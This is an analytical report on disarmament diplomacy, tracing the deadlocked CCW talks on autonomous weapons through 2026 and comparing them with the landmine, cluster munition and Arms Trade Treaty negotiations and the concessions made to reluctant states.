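CCW members first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in November 2013. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, the group is made up of government delegations, and all members can take part.

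Progress was slow from the start. In 2018, members decided to continue the talks with no clear objective and less time, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Handful of Countries* (2018), which reprinted a campaign press release. The group agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. At the Review Conference in December 2021, governments could not agree to start negotiations, and Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed the major military powers. By then, Russia and the United States had argued for a voluntary code of conduct instead of a binding agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*.

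The group's mandate did become more specific over these years. The 2021 version, reproduced in United Nations (2022), was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 the members replaced this with the wording about elements of an instrument, which left the instrument's legal nature open. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, called the new wording a "carefully crafted formula". Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, thought its caveats were meant to create an illusion of movement.

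In den Bosch wrote a draft and the group revised it over 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. Definitions took up much of the time. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", which most other states wanted to delete. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that by March 2026 Belgium was warning against a "consensus spree" in which members reached agreement by deleting paragraphs.

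### The experts' text of September 2026

The group adopted its text by consensus on the night of 4 September. The text is the only substantial document on these weapons that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have all accepted alongside the states that want a treaty.

It describes an autonomous weapon by its ability to identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. In den Bosch explained on the final day, according to a United Nations transcript, that the group had rejected proposals to define the weapon by its purpose or main function. A manufacturer therefore cannot escape the description by saying that a system was designed for something else. A weapon falls outside the description if soldiers have already picked a particular group of targets, such as one identified formation, but not if they only give it a category of targets to search for.

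The text also affirms that the laws of war apply, calls for control and human judgment, and lists ways to reduce risk and keep people accountable. The US delegation called the paragraphs on control a critical advance in the members' thinking.

The effect of consensus is clearer in what the group removed. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that, the day before adoption, In den Bosch told delegates he had deleted a paragraph because some of them would not accept "shall", which they considered treaty language. He would not use "should" instead, because that might weaken duties that states already had. Austria regretted the loss of the paragraph, which it said dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum and asked for no further dilution.

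The report was diluted further. At the preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Panama said the report lacked practical guidance on human judgment and control, as well as ethical considerations. France listed gaps on testing and on systems that change the limits of their own mission.

Some governments accepted the text but made clear they had conceded nothing. Turkey said every "must" referred only to duties a state already had, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted states to decide for themselves how to keep weapons under human control. China took a middle position, supporting further development of the rules and a mandate that all members could accept.

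The text is useful mainly as a starting point, since it doesn't require any army to change what it does. Members now share a description of the weapons they are debating, which they had lacked for a decade, and treaty drafters could use it in any forum.

### From "negotiate a protocol" to "elaborate an instrument"

The next question was whether to turn the text into law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Løvold writes a newsletter on the negotiations and works for Lex International, which campaigns for such a treaty. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject at the coming Review Conference, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of two years and a draft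 protocol by 2028.

Six days later, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution asking the CCW to move to negotiations on an instrument. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

The vote understates the opposition. Turkey, which had rejected any binding instrument in September, did not vote against the resolution, and neither did India, which had asked for more time to deliberate. The resolution also said "instrument" and not "treaty", so a state could support it and still prefer voluntary guidelines. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted only 66 CCW members ready in August to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Midway through the Review Conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported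 or were open to a binding instrument, which is a clear majority but far from the 128 that consensus requires.

Conference members repeatedly rewrote Schialer's mandate in closed meetings. The table uses the wording in Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. All times are Geneva time.

| When | What the mandate told the experts to do |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate, with a draft protocol due by 2028 |
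| Thursday 19 November, evening | The same, but with the main terms in square brackets, the sign of disagreement. "Consider and formulate" was an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol" |
| Friday 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law, and add rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
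| Saturday 21 November, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |
| Adopted shortly before 5:00 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By two in the morning, before the argument over "negotiate", the majority had already made its most important concession by giving up the word "protocol", and with it any commitment that the result would be binding. Russia's later deletions were partly symbolic, because diplomats often use "elaborate" for drafting treaties. For example, Russia sponsored the 2019 General Assembly resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention five years later. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" was more serious, because those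 words would at least have specified what kind of rules the experts should write.

### Different accounts of the same night

Nobody disputes the final wording, but reports of the outcome vary. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, describes a collapse caused by Russian objections. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, has a headline about the path that states had opened. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, emphasises two more years of discussion without a commitment to binding rules.

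They also differ over who was responsible. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in his headline, but nearly all the late objections he describes came from Russia. He reports a rumour among delegates that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), reported that Russia repeatedly took the floor on the last day and that Russian and American delegates gathered around the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni. Thöni told AFP only that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate".

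*各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, follows the AFP story closely, including the campaigners' complaints, but does not name any state that objected. It presents the result as an agreement to produce an instrument within two years.

According to Jurist, a legal news service, Switzerland defended the compromise as a significant step forward, since the need for consensus had ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but conceded that it might be seen as falling short. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that states were content to keep talking for a fourteenth year while the weapons were in use.

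The one good argument for optimism is that the subject of the mandate has advanced from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and "an instrument" in 2026. But that took five years, and Reuters reports that armies have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

### What consensus has bought so far

Defenders of consensus are right that the main developers of autonomous weapons were present at the talks. Their claim that a text these states accept will change more conduct than one they reject is weaker, because so far the states have accepted only a description of the weapons and a restatement of existing law that applies to them. States agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before armies depended on them, but armies may have come to depend on autonomous weapons during the talks.

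It also matters whether the reluctant states were bargaining or blocking. The American position in September looked at least partly like bargaining, since the delegation asked for a multi-year mandate, more sessions each year and specialist subgroups, and talked about what developing an instrument would need. Russia asked for a group that would "remain a forum for discussions". If the rumour about its instructions was correct, Russia would have rejected any wording that included "negotiate", and Friday night's concessions could not have changed that. The other delegations could not be sure of this at the time, and they did get Russia to accept some kind of process.

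The majority could also have refused the weak mandate. Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that did not aim at a protocol, but Brazil, one of the seven sponsors of the original proposal, argued on the last day that they could not "leave the table with empty hands". In 2011 fifty states had blocked a weak text on cluster munitions because they already had a strong treaty to protect. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons had no existing treaty, so even a weak mandate looked better than none.

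The experts will write their text in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Any member can object to the text, the choice of legal form and the adoption of a protocol. In den Bosch told Reuters in March 2026 that without agreement in the CCW, some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty elsewhere. Opponents of landmines did this after 1996.

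## Treaties made without the major powers: landmines and cluster munitions

Canada started the breakaway talks on landmines on 3 May 1996, as the CCW's Review Conference closed, by announcing a meeting of governments that wanted a total ban. By September 1997 those governments had written the treaty. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions ten years later. The biggest users of both weapons did not join either treaty, but reluctant states got different results in the two sets of talks. In 1997 the United States brought a list of conditions to the final conference and the other states refused them, whereas in 2008 it stayed away and its allies obtained a clause on joint military operations that the mine ban does not have.

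### How a like-minded process works

The two processes followed the same steps. The landmine figures in the table come from *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) and *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997), and the cluster munition figures come from *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie, 2008). Maslen and Herby attended the final landmine talks for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Borrie, a former New Zealand diplomat, followed the cluster munition talks as a UN researcher.

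| Step | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Public aim and deadline | Ottawa, October 1996: sign a total ban before the end of 1997 | Oslo, February 2007: conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 |
| Draft text | Three drafts by Austria | Successive drafts by a core group of seven states |
| Declaration that admits states to the final talks | Brussels, June 1997: 97 states | Wellington, February 2008: 119 states by the first week in Dublin |
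| Final conference | Oslo, 1 to 18 September 1997: 90 participants, 32 observers | Dublin, 19 to 30 May 2008: 107 participants |
| Voting | Allowed, never used | Allowed, never used |

Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, ended the Ottawa conference by challenging every government to return and sign a treaty within 14 months. The governments there were not expecting this, and only about 50 had publicly supported a worldwide ban.

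Much of the organisers' power came from controlling the draft. In the CCW, every objection can add more square brackets to the text. Austria, and later the cluster munition core group (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru), heard views at open conferences and then rewrote the draft to reflect what they judged to be the balance of opinion. At Wellington the chair, New Zealand ambassador Don MacKay, refused to change the draft. He put rival proposals into a separate compendium, and the conference sent the draft to Dublin as the basic proposal.

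The voting rule at the 1997 Oslo conference protected the Austrian draft, because any contested amendment needed the support of two-thirds of the participants. Velin reports that the African delegations, which included some of the most heavily mined countries, were determined to have a ban without exceptions. She lists 26 African delegations among the 90 participants. If everyone had voted, 31 votes would have been enough to defeat an amendment, and the African delegations could easily have found five more. The chair, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, never had to call a vote because he could judge where the majority stood.

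States that had not endorsed the declaration could attend as observers, as Russia and India did at Oslo, but could not vote. States that had endorsed it gained nothing by delaying, because the talks had a deadline. In Dublin the conference president, Irish ambassador Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, told delegates that they would adopt a convention by the end of the following week.

Campaigners took part in both negotiations. In the 1997 landmine talks, at least four governments (Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands) put a campaigner on their delegation, and some campaigners negotiated for their government on the article covering mine clearance and help for victims. In the cluster munition talks, the Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, had its own specialist on each disputed subject. The political scientist Petrova (2018) argues that campaigners moved decisions about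 the use of force out of a closed circle of commanders and arms control diplomats and into public debate. Borrie's history *Unacceptable Harm* (2009) reports that British, Danish and German diplomats complained that campaigners were running the cluster munition process. After the treaties took effect, campaigners also did much of the work of checking compliance. Their own *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* describes their reporting as the de facto monitoring regime for both bans.

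### What the United States wanted in Oslo

The United States largely ignored the landmine talks until 18 August 1997, two weeks before the final conference. The White House then announced that the country would take part and hoped to sign, according to a statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Decision to Join Ottawa Process on Landmines* (1997). To participate fully, the United States had to endorse the Brussels Declaration, which called for a comprehensive ban. Many supporters of the ban would have preferred it to stay away rather than come to change the text, according to the Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*.

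Sources list between two and five American conditions, partly because the delegation changed its position during the talks. Holly Burkhalter, who coordinated the US campaign for a ban, wrote for the Institute for Policy Studies that the delegation offered five amendments as a package. The table combines her list with the amendments that Maslen and Herby record.

| Condition | What it would have protected | Result |
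|---|---|---|
| An exception for activities supporting the UN Command in Korea | Mines for the defence of South Korea | Refused, after which the Americans proposed a deferral instead |
| A right to put off some duties for nine years | Time to develop alternatives to mines | Refused |
| A changed definition, so that an anti-personnel mine "near" an anti-tank mine would not count | Three American anti-tank systems that include anti-personnel mines | Refused |
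| An exemption for mines on a member's territory that it does not own | American stocks in allied countries | Refused |
| A right to withdraw if attacked | Freedom to use mines in a war | Refused; a withdrawal cannot take effect while the state is at war |
| A right to make reservations | Opt-outs from particular duties | Refused; the treaty forbids them |

In the best-known case, Korea, President Clinton argued that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a million North Korean soldiers 27 miles from Seoul, and that mines would slow an attack until reinforcements arrived. The Korean minefields ran through a zone without villages or civilians. The White House's *U.S. Requirements for Landmines in Korea* (1997) gave 2006 as the target for having alternatives ready.

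According to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, by the end the delegation had dropped its request for a permanent exception for Korea and asked instead for a nine-year grace period. The Spokesman-Review, an American newspaper, added the ten years the treaty allows for clearing mines already in the ground and concluded that full compliance could have taken 19 years.

The dispute over the definition was about systems that scatter anti-tank mines together with anti-personnel mines, which stop enemy soldiers from disabling the anti-tank mines. The treaty already allowed an anti-tank mine to have an anti-handling device, a fuse that sets off the mine if someone tampers with it. The Americans wanted to count a separate anti-personnel mine lying nearby as such a device. One negotiator told Velin that this was putting a false label on the mine.

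Clinton complained that the treaty spared other countries' anti-tank systems but banned American ones. He had a point, since some of the states writing the ban kept anti-tank mines with devices that could kill a person. He could also argue that American mines of this type were not the ones maiming farmers years after a war. *Amended Mines Protocol* (1998), a report by the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, describes a test of 32,000 self-destructing mines in which only one missed its set time, by an hour. Campaigners replied that the treaty allowed anti-handling devices only if it took a deliberate act to set them off. Burkhalter added that if the richest army kept its expensive mines while poorer ones gave up cheap ones, the ban would lose force for everyone.

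### Why the other states refused

Many delegates feared that one exception would lead to others. Maslen and Herby describe an unnamed state's proposal to let members use mines in "exceptional circumstances" for national security. Velin attributes almost the same request to Venezuela. If the conference had exempted Korea, it would have struggled to explain why Venezuela had to accept the full ban. The deferral carried a similar risk, because negotiators discussed it as an option for any state.

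The United States was bargaining, but delegates also told Velin that weakening the text to get its signature would not bring in Russia or China, which were not going to sign a clear ban in any form.

On 16 September the Americans asked for and got a day's suspension, according to the ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines* (1997). The Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, called Clinton about a deal in which the United States would keep only the long deferral. Campaigners and the firmest supporters of the ban denounced the idea, and on 17 September the conference agreed to adopt the text without it. Axworthy said afterwards that the governments in Oslo were "not prepared to pay any price" for American participation.

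The treaty gained a ban on use with no exceptions and a clearer definition of antipersonnel mines than the 1996 limits had. But its supporters compromised on time. Austria's first draft gave members one year to destroy their stocks, its second gave three, and the final text gives four. The period for clearing mined land grew from five years to ten, with extensions, because countries such as Mozambique could not have met the original deadline. So the conference made allowances for states that wanted to disarm but lacked the means, and refused exceptions to states that wanted to keep using mines.

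### What a deal with Washington would have been worth

Refusing the American conditions drove away fewer US allies than it might have. In September 1997 Japan, Spain and Australia had not committed to signing. Japan had wanted a grace period, and Australia was willing to accept some of the American demands. All three signed in December with more than 100 other governments, and by mid-2000 every NATO member except the United States and Turkey had signed. Greece and Turkey, also expected holdouts, became parties together in 2003. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and both Koreas stayed out.

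A British diplomat told the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, that the treaty would have been stronger with the United States in it. It would have been if the United States had ratified it. But ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate, and according to the committee's report, most of the committee's members supported the decision not to sign and considered mines an essential military capability. The report also says the Clinton administration believed that only a ban including the main producers would do much good, and that those states would negotiate one only in the Conference on Disarmament. To bring the United States in, the governments in Oslo would probably have weakened the ban for every member and received a signature without ratification, as later happened with the Arms Trade Treaty.

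The American offer still had some value, because once the nine-year deferral ended, a United States that had ratified would have had the same obligations as the other parties. On the day he rejected the treaty, Clinton ordered the Pentagon to find replacements that would let it stop using anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003 and in Korea by 2006. No treaty bound the United States to these targets, so it could later change them on its own.

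### Cluster munitions: a vaguer aim and more reluctant states inside

The cluster munition talks began with a looser commitment. The states that met in Oslo in February 2007 agreed to prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", which left open whether some kinds were acceptable. France, Germany and the United Kingdom, all of which used or produced the weapon, could therefore join the process and argue that their own models were acceptable.

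During 2007 a group of these states, mainly US allies, began to work together. They included Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Diplomats called the group the "Like-minded", a confusing name for the delegations that disagreed most with the organisers, so this report uses "the allied group". Its members wanted exceptions for some of their weapons, a transition period during which they could still use the rest, and protection for their soldiers when fighting alongside the Americans.

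The core group made its decisive move on weapons in the Vienna draft of late 2007, which left out the words about unacceptable harm. The treaty would now ban everything that met its definition of a cluster munition unless the text listed an exception, so supporters of a weapon had to prove that it deserved one. Two of the three open places on the list of exceptions went to munitions whose contents do not explode, such as flares, and the allied group fought over the third.

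A favourite argument for keeping cluster munitions was that self-destruct mechanisms solved the problem of unexploded submunitions. A report by Norwegian defence researchers, a Norwegian aid organisation and a British bomb disposal expert seriously weakened this argument. They examined the M85, a submunition with such a mechanism in some versions, using Norwegian test results and surveys of southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired it in 2006. They found that the M85 still left too many live explosives behind to be considered safe.

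In Dublin MacKay went through the proposed exceptions in meetings open to campaigners and the ICRC, taking each one up again until its supporters accepted less. A weapon escapes the ban under the final text only if it meets all of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each is designed to detect and attack a single target
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic feature that deactivates it if that fails.

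This exception spared the German SMArt 155 and the French and Swedish BONUS, artillery shells that each release two submunitions to search for armoured vehicles. The treaty also covers only submunitions below 20 kilograms, so a French missile designed to destroy runways was exempt too. France had already concluded from an internal review that most of its other cluster munitions were of limited use, so it gave up little that it valued. The states that wanted no exceptions at all, the "teetotallers", reluctantly accepted these and in return defeated the transition period.

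The concession on definitions was small, since members could keep only a few specialised weapons and the treaty banned virtually every cluster munition that armies had used until then.

### Article 21 and the problem of fighting beside non-parties

Both treaties forbid members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what they ban. Under the mine ban, several US allies responded with declarations about joint operations. For cluster munitions, they wanted protection in the treaty itself. Allied troops often rely on American aircraft and artillery, and a soldier who called for support might get cluster munitions. A national court could then ask whether the soldier had assisted a banned act.

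The United States was absent from the talks but encouraged these worries. Human Rights Watch (2024) notes that leaked diplomatic cables show Washington trying to influence the outcome through allies and other states. In late April 2008, an American official publicly warned that cooperation within NATO was "in the crosshairs of the Oslo treaty". Another claimed that the draft would prevent American ships from delivering disaster relief in member countries, a claim that puzzled even NATO delegations in Dublin.

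O'Ceallaigh asked the Swiss ambassador Christine Schraner Burgener to find a solution. Switzerland belonged to the allied group but was neutral, so it had little at stake in joint operations. She worked first with about 15 delegations, and military lawyers from Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom did most of the talking. They soon agreed to leave the ban in Article 1 unchanged and put the new language in what became Article 21.

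Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions requires members to encourage other states to join. Members must also tell the non-parties they work with what the treaty requires of members, and make their "best efforts" to discourage the use of cluster munitions. The third paragraph allows members, "notwithstanding" Article 1, to take part in military cooperation and operations with non-parties that might do what the treaty bans. Under the fourth paragraph, members still may not make, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use cluster munitions themselves, or expressly request their use when the choice of munition is theirs alone.

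A Canadian officer may radio for American artillery support without knowing which shells will be used, but may not ask for cluster shells if the choice of munitions is entirely Canada's.

The hardest problem was American bases. The United Kingdom was legally responsible for bases on its territory, such as Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, but the Americans controlled them in practice and probably kept cluster munitions there. The British therefore wanted a sentence allowing members to "host" non-parties engaged in banned activities. Italy and Japan had similar worries, while Germany, under its agreements with Washington, did not exercise legal jurisdiction over the American bases on its soil. Many delegations saw the hosting sentence as a loophole, and by the second week it was clear that they would not accept it.

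### How Britain changed sides

The British delegation arrived in Dublin defending two cluster munitions, the M85 and the M73 rocket fired from Apache helicopters. On 19 May, the opening day, The Times printed a letter from several retired British generals urging the government to give up its remaining stocks. Two days later the prime minister, Gordon Brown, asked the defence ministry to review them. On 27 May the Guardian reported that Britain was about to scrap all its cluster munitions, and Brown confirmed the next day that he had told his negotiators to support a ban on all cluster bombs, including those in service.

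That same evening Britain accepted a version of Article 21 without the hosting sentence. In his book, Borrie allows that this may have been a late and painful concession, but he doubts how serious Britain's difficulty had been, since its other main objections seemed to disappear at about the same time. Lebanon then asked to add the word "strongly" to a passage encouraging past users to help clear unexploded submunitions. Britain, which had opposed this earlier, agreed within two minutes.

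Petrova used the terms "rhetorical entrapment" and "normative enticement" in the title of a 2016 article on how Britain went from obstructing the ban to championing it. A government is trapped when opponents can hold it to its own public statements, and enticed when it wants credit for supporting a new rule. Both terms fit Britain's record. After signing the Oslo Declaration, Britain could defend a weapon only by claiming that it did not cause unacceptable harm, and few people believed that claim after the M85 report and the generals' letter. In *Banning Obsolete Weapons or Reshaping Perceptions of Military Utility* (2010), Petrova argues that campaigners succeeded partly by challenging the military case for mines and cluster munitions as well as describing the harm.

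The decision rule mattered too, because a British refusal would have blocked the text in the CCW but not in Dublin. By the second week, O'Ceallaigh's team knew there would be a treaty with or without Britain, though they feared that other US allies might stay out if Britain did. Refusing would have left Britain outside a treaty that France and Germany were ready to join, and facing a hostile press at home. The United States walked out when it faced a similar choice in 1997, so the threat of being left out works only on governments that care about being included.

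### The two texts compared

The two treaties have a similar structure, and the cluster munitions ban takes much of its wording from the mine ban. The table shows the articles that matter most for reluctant states.

| Subject | Mine ban | Cluster munitions ban |
|---|---|---|
| Banned acts (Article 1 of both) | Use, development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, transfer, and helping anyone do these | The same |
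| Weapons left out (Article 2 of both) | Anti-vehicle mines, including those with anti-handling devices | Munitions that meet all the conditions on number, weight, targeting and fuses |
| Stocks kept for training (Article 3 of both) | The minimum necessary | The minimum necessary, which may also be used to develop countermeasures |
| Destruction of other stocks | Article 4: four years, no extension | Article 3: eight years, with extensions |
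| Stocks the duty covers | Those a member owns or possesses, or that are under its "jurisdiction or control" | Those under its "jurisdiction and control" |
| Joint operations with non-parties | No article | Article 21 |
| Reservations (Article 19 of both) | None | None |

The change from "or" to "and" received much less attention than Article 21, but it could matter for American bases. Under the mine ban, a government with legal authority over a base is responsible for the mines stored there, even if foreign soldiers control them. Under the cluster munitions ban, the same government might argue that it has jurisdiction but not control. The 1997 conference had explicitly refused the United States an exemption for foreign-owned stocks.

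The mine ban does not mention joint operations, but this did not make it strict in practice. Several allies had issued declarations protecting joint operations, and Maslen and Herby understood Canada's to also cover the transit of foreign-owned mines across a member's territory. They found that negotiators disagreed about whether such transit counted as a banned transfer. Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions gave every member a permission that a few allies had claimed for themselves under the mine ban, but it also added a duty to discourage use, which the mine ban lacks.

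### The argument over Article 21, and the shells sent to Ukraine

Human Rights Watch (2010) recorded that states left Dublin with different views of what they had agreed. On the broad reading, the word "notwithstanding" suspends the ban on assistance during joint operations, so members are bound only by the short list of prohibitions in the article's fourth paragraph. On the narrow reading, the article protects a member's soldiers from liability for merely taking part in joint operations, and deliberately helping with a cluster attack remains illegal.

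The argument for the narrow reading is stronger, because it makes little sense to require members to discourage the use of cluster munitions and also let them help with it. But supporters of the broad reading can point out that negotiators had the chance to rule it out and did not. In Dublin, Norway's lawyers proposed wording to make clear that the article did not change members' obligations, but the allied group preferred the looser draft. When the Cluster Munition Coalition asked for a last-minute clarification, Canada refused to reopen the text.

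In a December 2008 message to Afghanistan, quoted by the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2011), the United States interpreted "military cooperation and operations" very broadly, to include transporting cluster munitions through a member's territory and storing them there. By 2023 at least 35 members had taken the opposite view, that the treaty bans transit across their land, airspace or waters, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

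These interpretations began to matter in practice in July 2023, when the United States announced that it would send cluster munitions to Ukraine. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* mentions a further announcement that September. A US Army spokesperson later confirmed that some of the shells had come from a US base at Miesau in Germany and had crossed Germany and Poland, as Human Rights Watch (2024) told the treaty's members in September 2024. Poland, Ukraine and the United States have never joined the ban, so Germany was the only one of the four countries with duties under it.

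Article 21 is a weak defence for Germany. It was designed for operations in which a member's forces take part with those of a non-party, but here one non-party was supplying another across a member's territory. Germany may have had no jurisdiction inside the base, but the shells also had to cross the rest of the country. The American reading would permit the shipment, and the reading of the 35 members would forbid it. The German government avoided choosing between them. Its defence minister and other officials said they could not confirm whether the Americans had cluster munitions in Germany or had moved them through it.

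The British government has also relied on the clause without settling its meaning. According to Westminster Brief's *Cluster Munitions Convention*, a member of parliament challenged a minister in June 2025 on whether it would survive a legal case. The member cited a 2010 study by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School that concluded that the ban on assistance applies at all times.

Members can still choose to apply the treaty strictly. The United States removed its cluster munitions from its bases in the United Kingdom and Norway in 2010, but it may have kept stocks in Germany, Italy and Spain, where the same article was in force.

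### Did the clause buy members?

Borrie writes that the states most concerned about joint operations would not join without a workable solution. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom all joined after getting one. Their membership mattered because Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and France held most of the submunitions that members have destroyed. Finland, also in the allied group, did not join.

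It is harder to know whether these states would have joined anyway. All eight had joined the mine ban without such a clause, and Britain's reversal in Dublin suggests that some of the allied group's demands were less firm than they sounded. But mines were a poor guide to the risks of joint operations with cluster munitions, because an army can usually avoid laying mines with an ally but can't easily check what every American aircraft overhead is carrying.

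The clause also gave outsiders a reason to criticise the treaty. *Cluster Munition Monitor 2021* (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2021) reports that Brazil, which has not signed, argues that the interoperability provision undermines the ban. Other non-parties have given their own reasons for not joining, and Brazil probably would not sign even if members deleted Article 21.

The concession was probably worth making. Unlike most of what the United States had asked for in 1997, it did not let any member keep a weapon, and it helped to bring in the states with the most weapons to destroy. It did weaken the limits on what members may do for other states, and the journey from Miesau shows that this has had practical effects. The hosting sentence would have been much worse, because it would have openly allowed members to host the stocks that the United States removed from Britain two years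 later.

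## Seeking consensus, then voting: the Arms Trade Treaty

Supporters of a treaty on the arms trade stayed in the UN to write it, whereas the opponents of landmines and cluster munitions had left the CCW to write theirs. They wanted the largest exporters to take part, and in 2009 they accepted a consensus rule to secure American participation. After two conferences had ended without agreement, they took the text to the General Assembly in 2013 and won a vote, though they had written it while every state still had a veto.

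### Why the United States wanted consensus

In 1997 Óscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica, and other winners of the Nobel Peace Prize drew up a code of conduct for arms sales. According to Small Arms Survey's *Breaking New Ground?* (2014), a history and legal analysis of the treaty, the idea gained support among governments only when Costa Rica and the United Kingdom began to promote it. In October 2006 seven governments proposed that the UN look into a treaty. The General Assembly agreed in December by 153 votes to 1, with 24 abstentions. The United States voted against, and China, India and Russia abstained.

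The Obama administration reversed the American position in October 2009. Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, said the United States would support negotiations as long as the conference worked by consensus (Arms Control Association, 2009). According to the association's magazine, Arms Control Today, she argued that consensus would win the treaty the widest possible support and keep out loopholes that irresponsible exporters could use. On 30 October a committee of the General Assembly approved a conference for 2012 on those terms.

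The decision drew opposite criticisms, both of which proved correct. Amnesty International and Oxfam welcomed the American shift, but warned in Amnesty's *US joins Arms Trade Treaty talks, but at high price* (2009) that giving every state a veto would weaken the treaty. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that the United States could not guarantee that the conference would stick to consensus.

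The committee vote in 2009 was 153 to 1, with 19 abstentions, so American support had not increased the number of votes in favour since 2006. A large majority had already wanted a treaty, but it had not included the country that sold the most weapons.

### July 2012: the United States asks for more time

The conference met in New York for four weeks. On 26 July its president, the Argentine diplomat Roberto García Moritán, circulated a draft that most delegations expected to adopt the next day. Instead the US delegation, on White House instructions, asked for another round of talks, and Russia, Cuba, North Korea and Venezuela supported the request. More than 90 states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, replied in a joint statement that "compromises have had to be made" but that the text had overwhelming support.

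Many of those compromises were for the United States. In Global Observatory's *The UN Conference on an Arms Trade Treaty* (2012), Paul Holtom, then director of SIPRI's research on arms transfers, said the United States had refused any duty to mark ammunition or report its transfer. It had also opposed a ban on supplying armed groups that no government had authorised to receive weapons. The draft included neither the duty nor the ban. Holtom thought the delay owed more to the coming presidential election than to the draft's content. On the last day of the conference, 51 US senators threatened to oppose an agreement, according to RNZ's *Talks on tackling conventional arms trade break down* (2012).

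The United States was bargaining, but if Holtom was right, by then it needed more time, so the other delegations could not have won its consent that week by softening anything else.

### March 2013: three states block, and the majority votes

The General Assembly called a final conference for 18 to 28 March 2013, which would again decide by consensus and would start from the July draft. This time the United States supported the result, but Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it. They complained that the text was flawed and did not ban sales to rebel groups, according to The Moscow Times' *Iran, North Korea, Syria Block UN Arms Trade Treaty*.

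Syria's complaint was practical, because its government was fighting rebels whom Britain and France wanted to be free to arm. But the text also forbade sales to governments known to be attacking civilians, and many states and experts thought this ruled out arming Bashar al-Assad, according to *UN General Assembly Adopts Arms Trade Treaty In Overwhelming Vote* (Abramson, 2013). So a ban on supplying rebels might not have been enough to win Syria over.

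Mexico proposed adopting the treaty anyway, arguing that the UN has no definition of consensus. Costa Rica and Japan agreed. The Russian delegation called the idea "a manipulation of consensus", according to Fox News' *Iran, North Korea and Syria block UN arms trade treaty*, and Peter Woolcott, the Australian president of the conference, ruled that there was no consensus. The British ambassador to the UN then asked for a quick vote in the General Assembly, which had adopted the nuclear test ban treaty by vote in 1996 after consensus failed.

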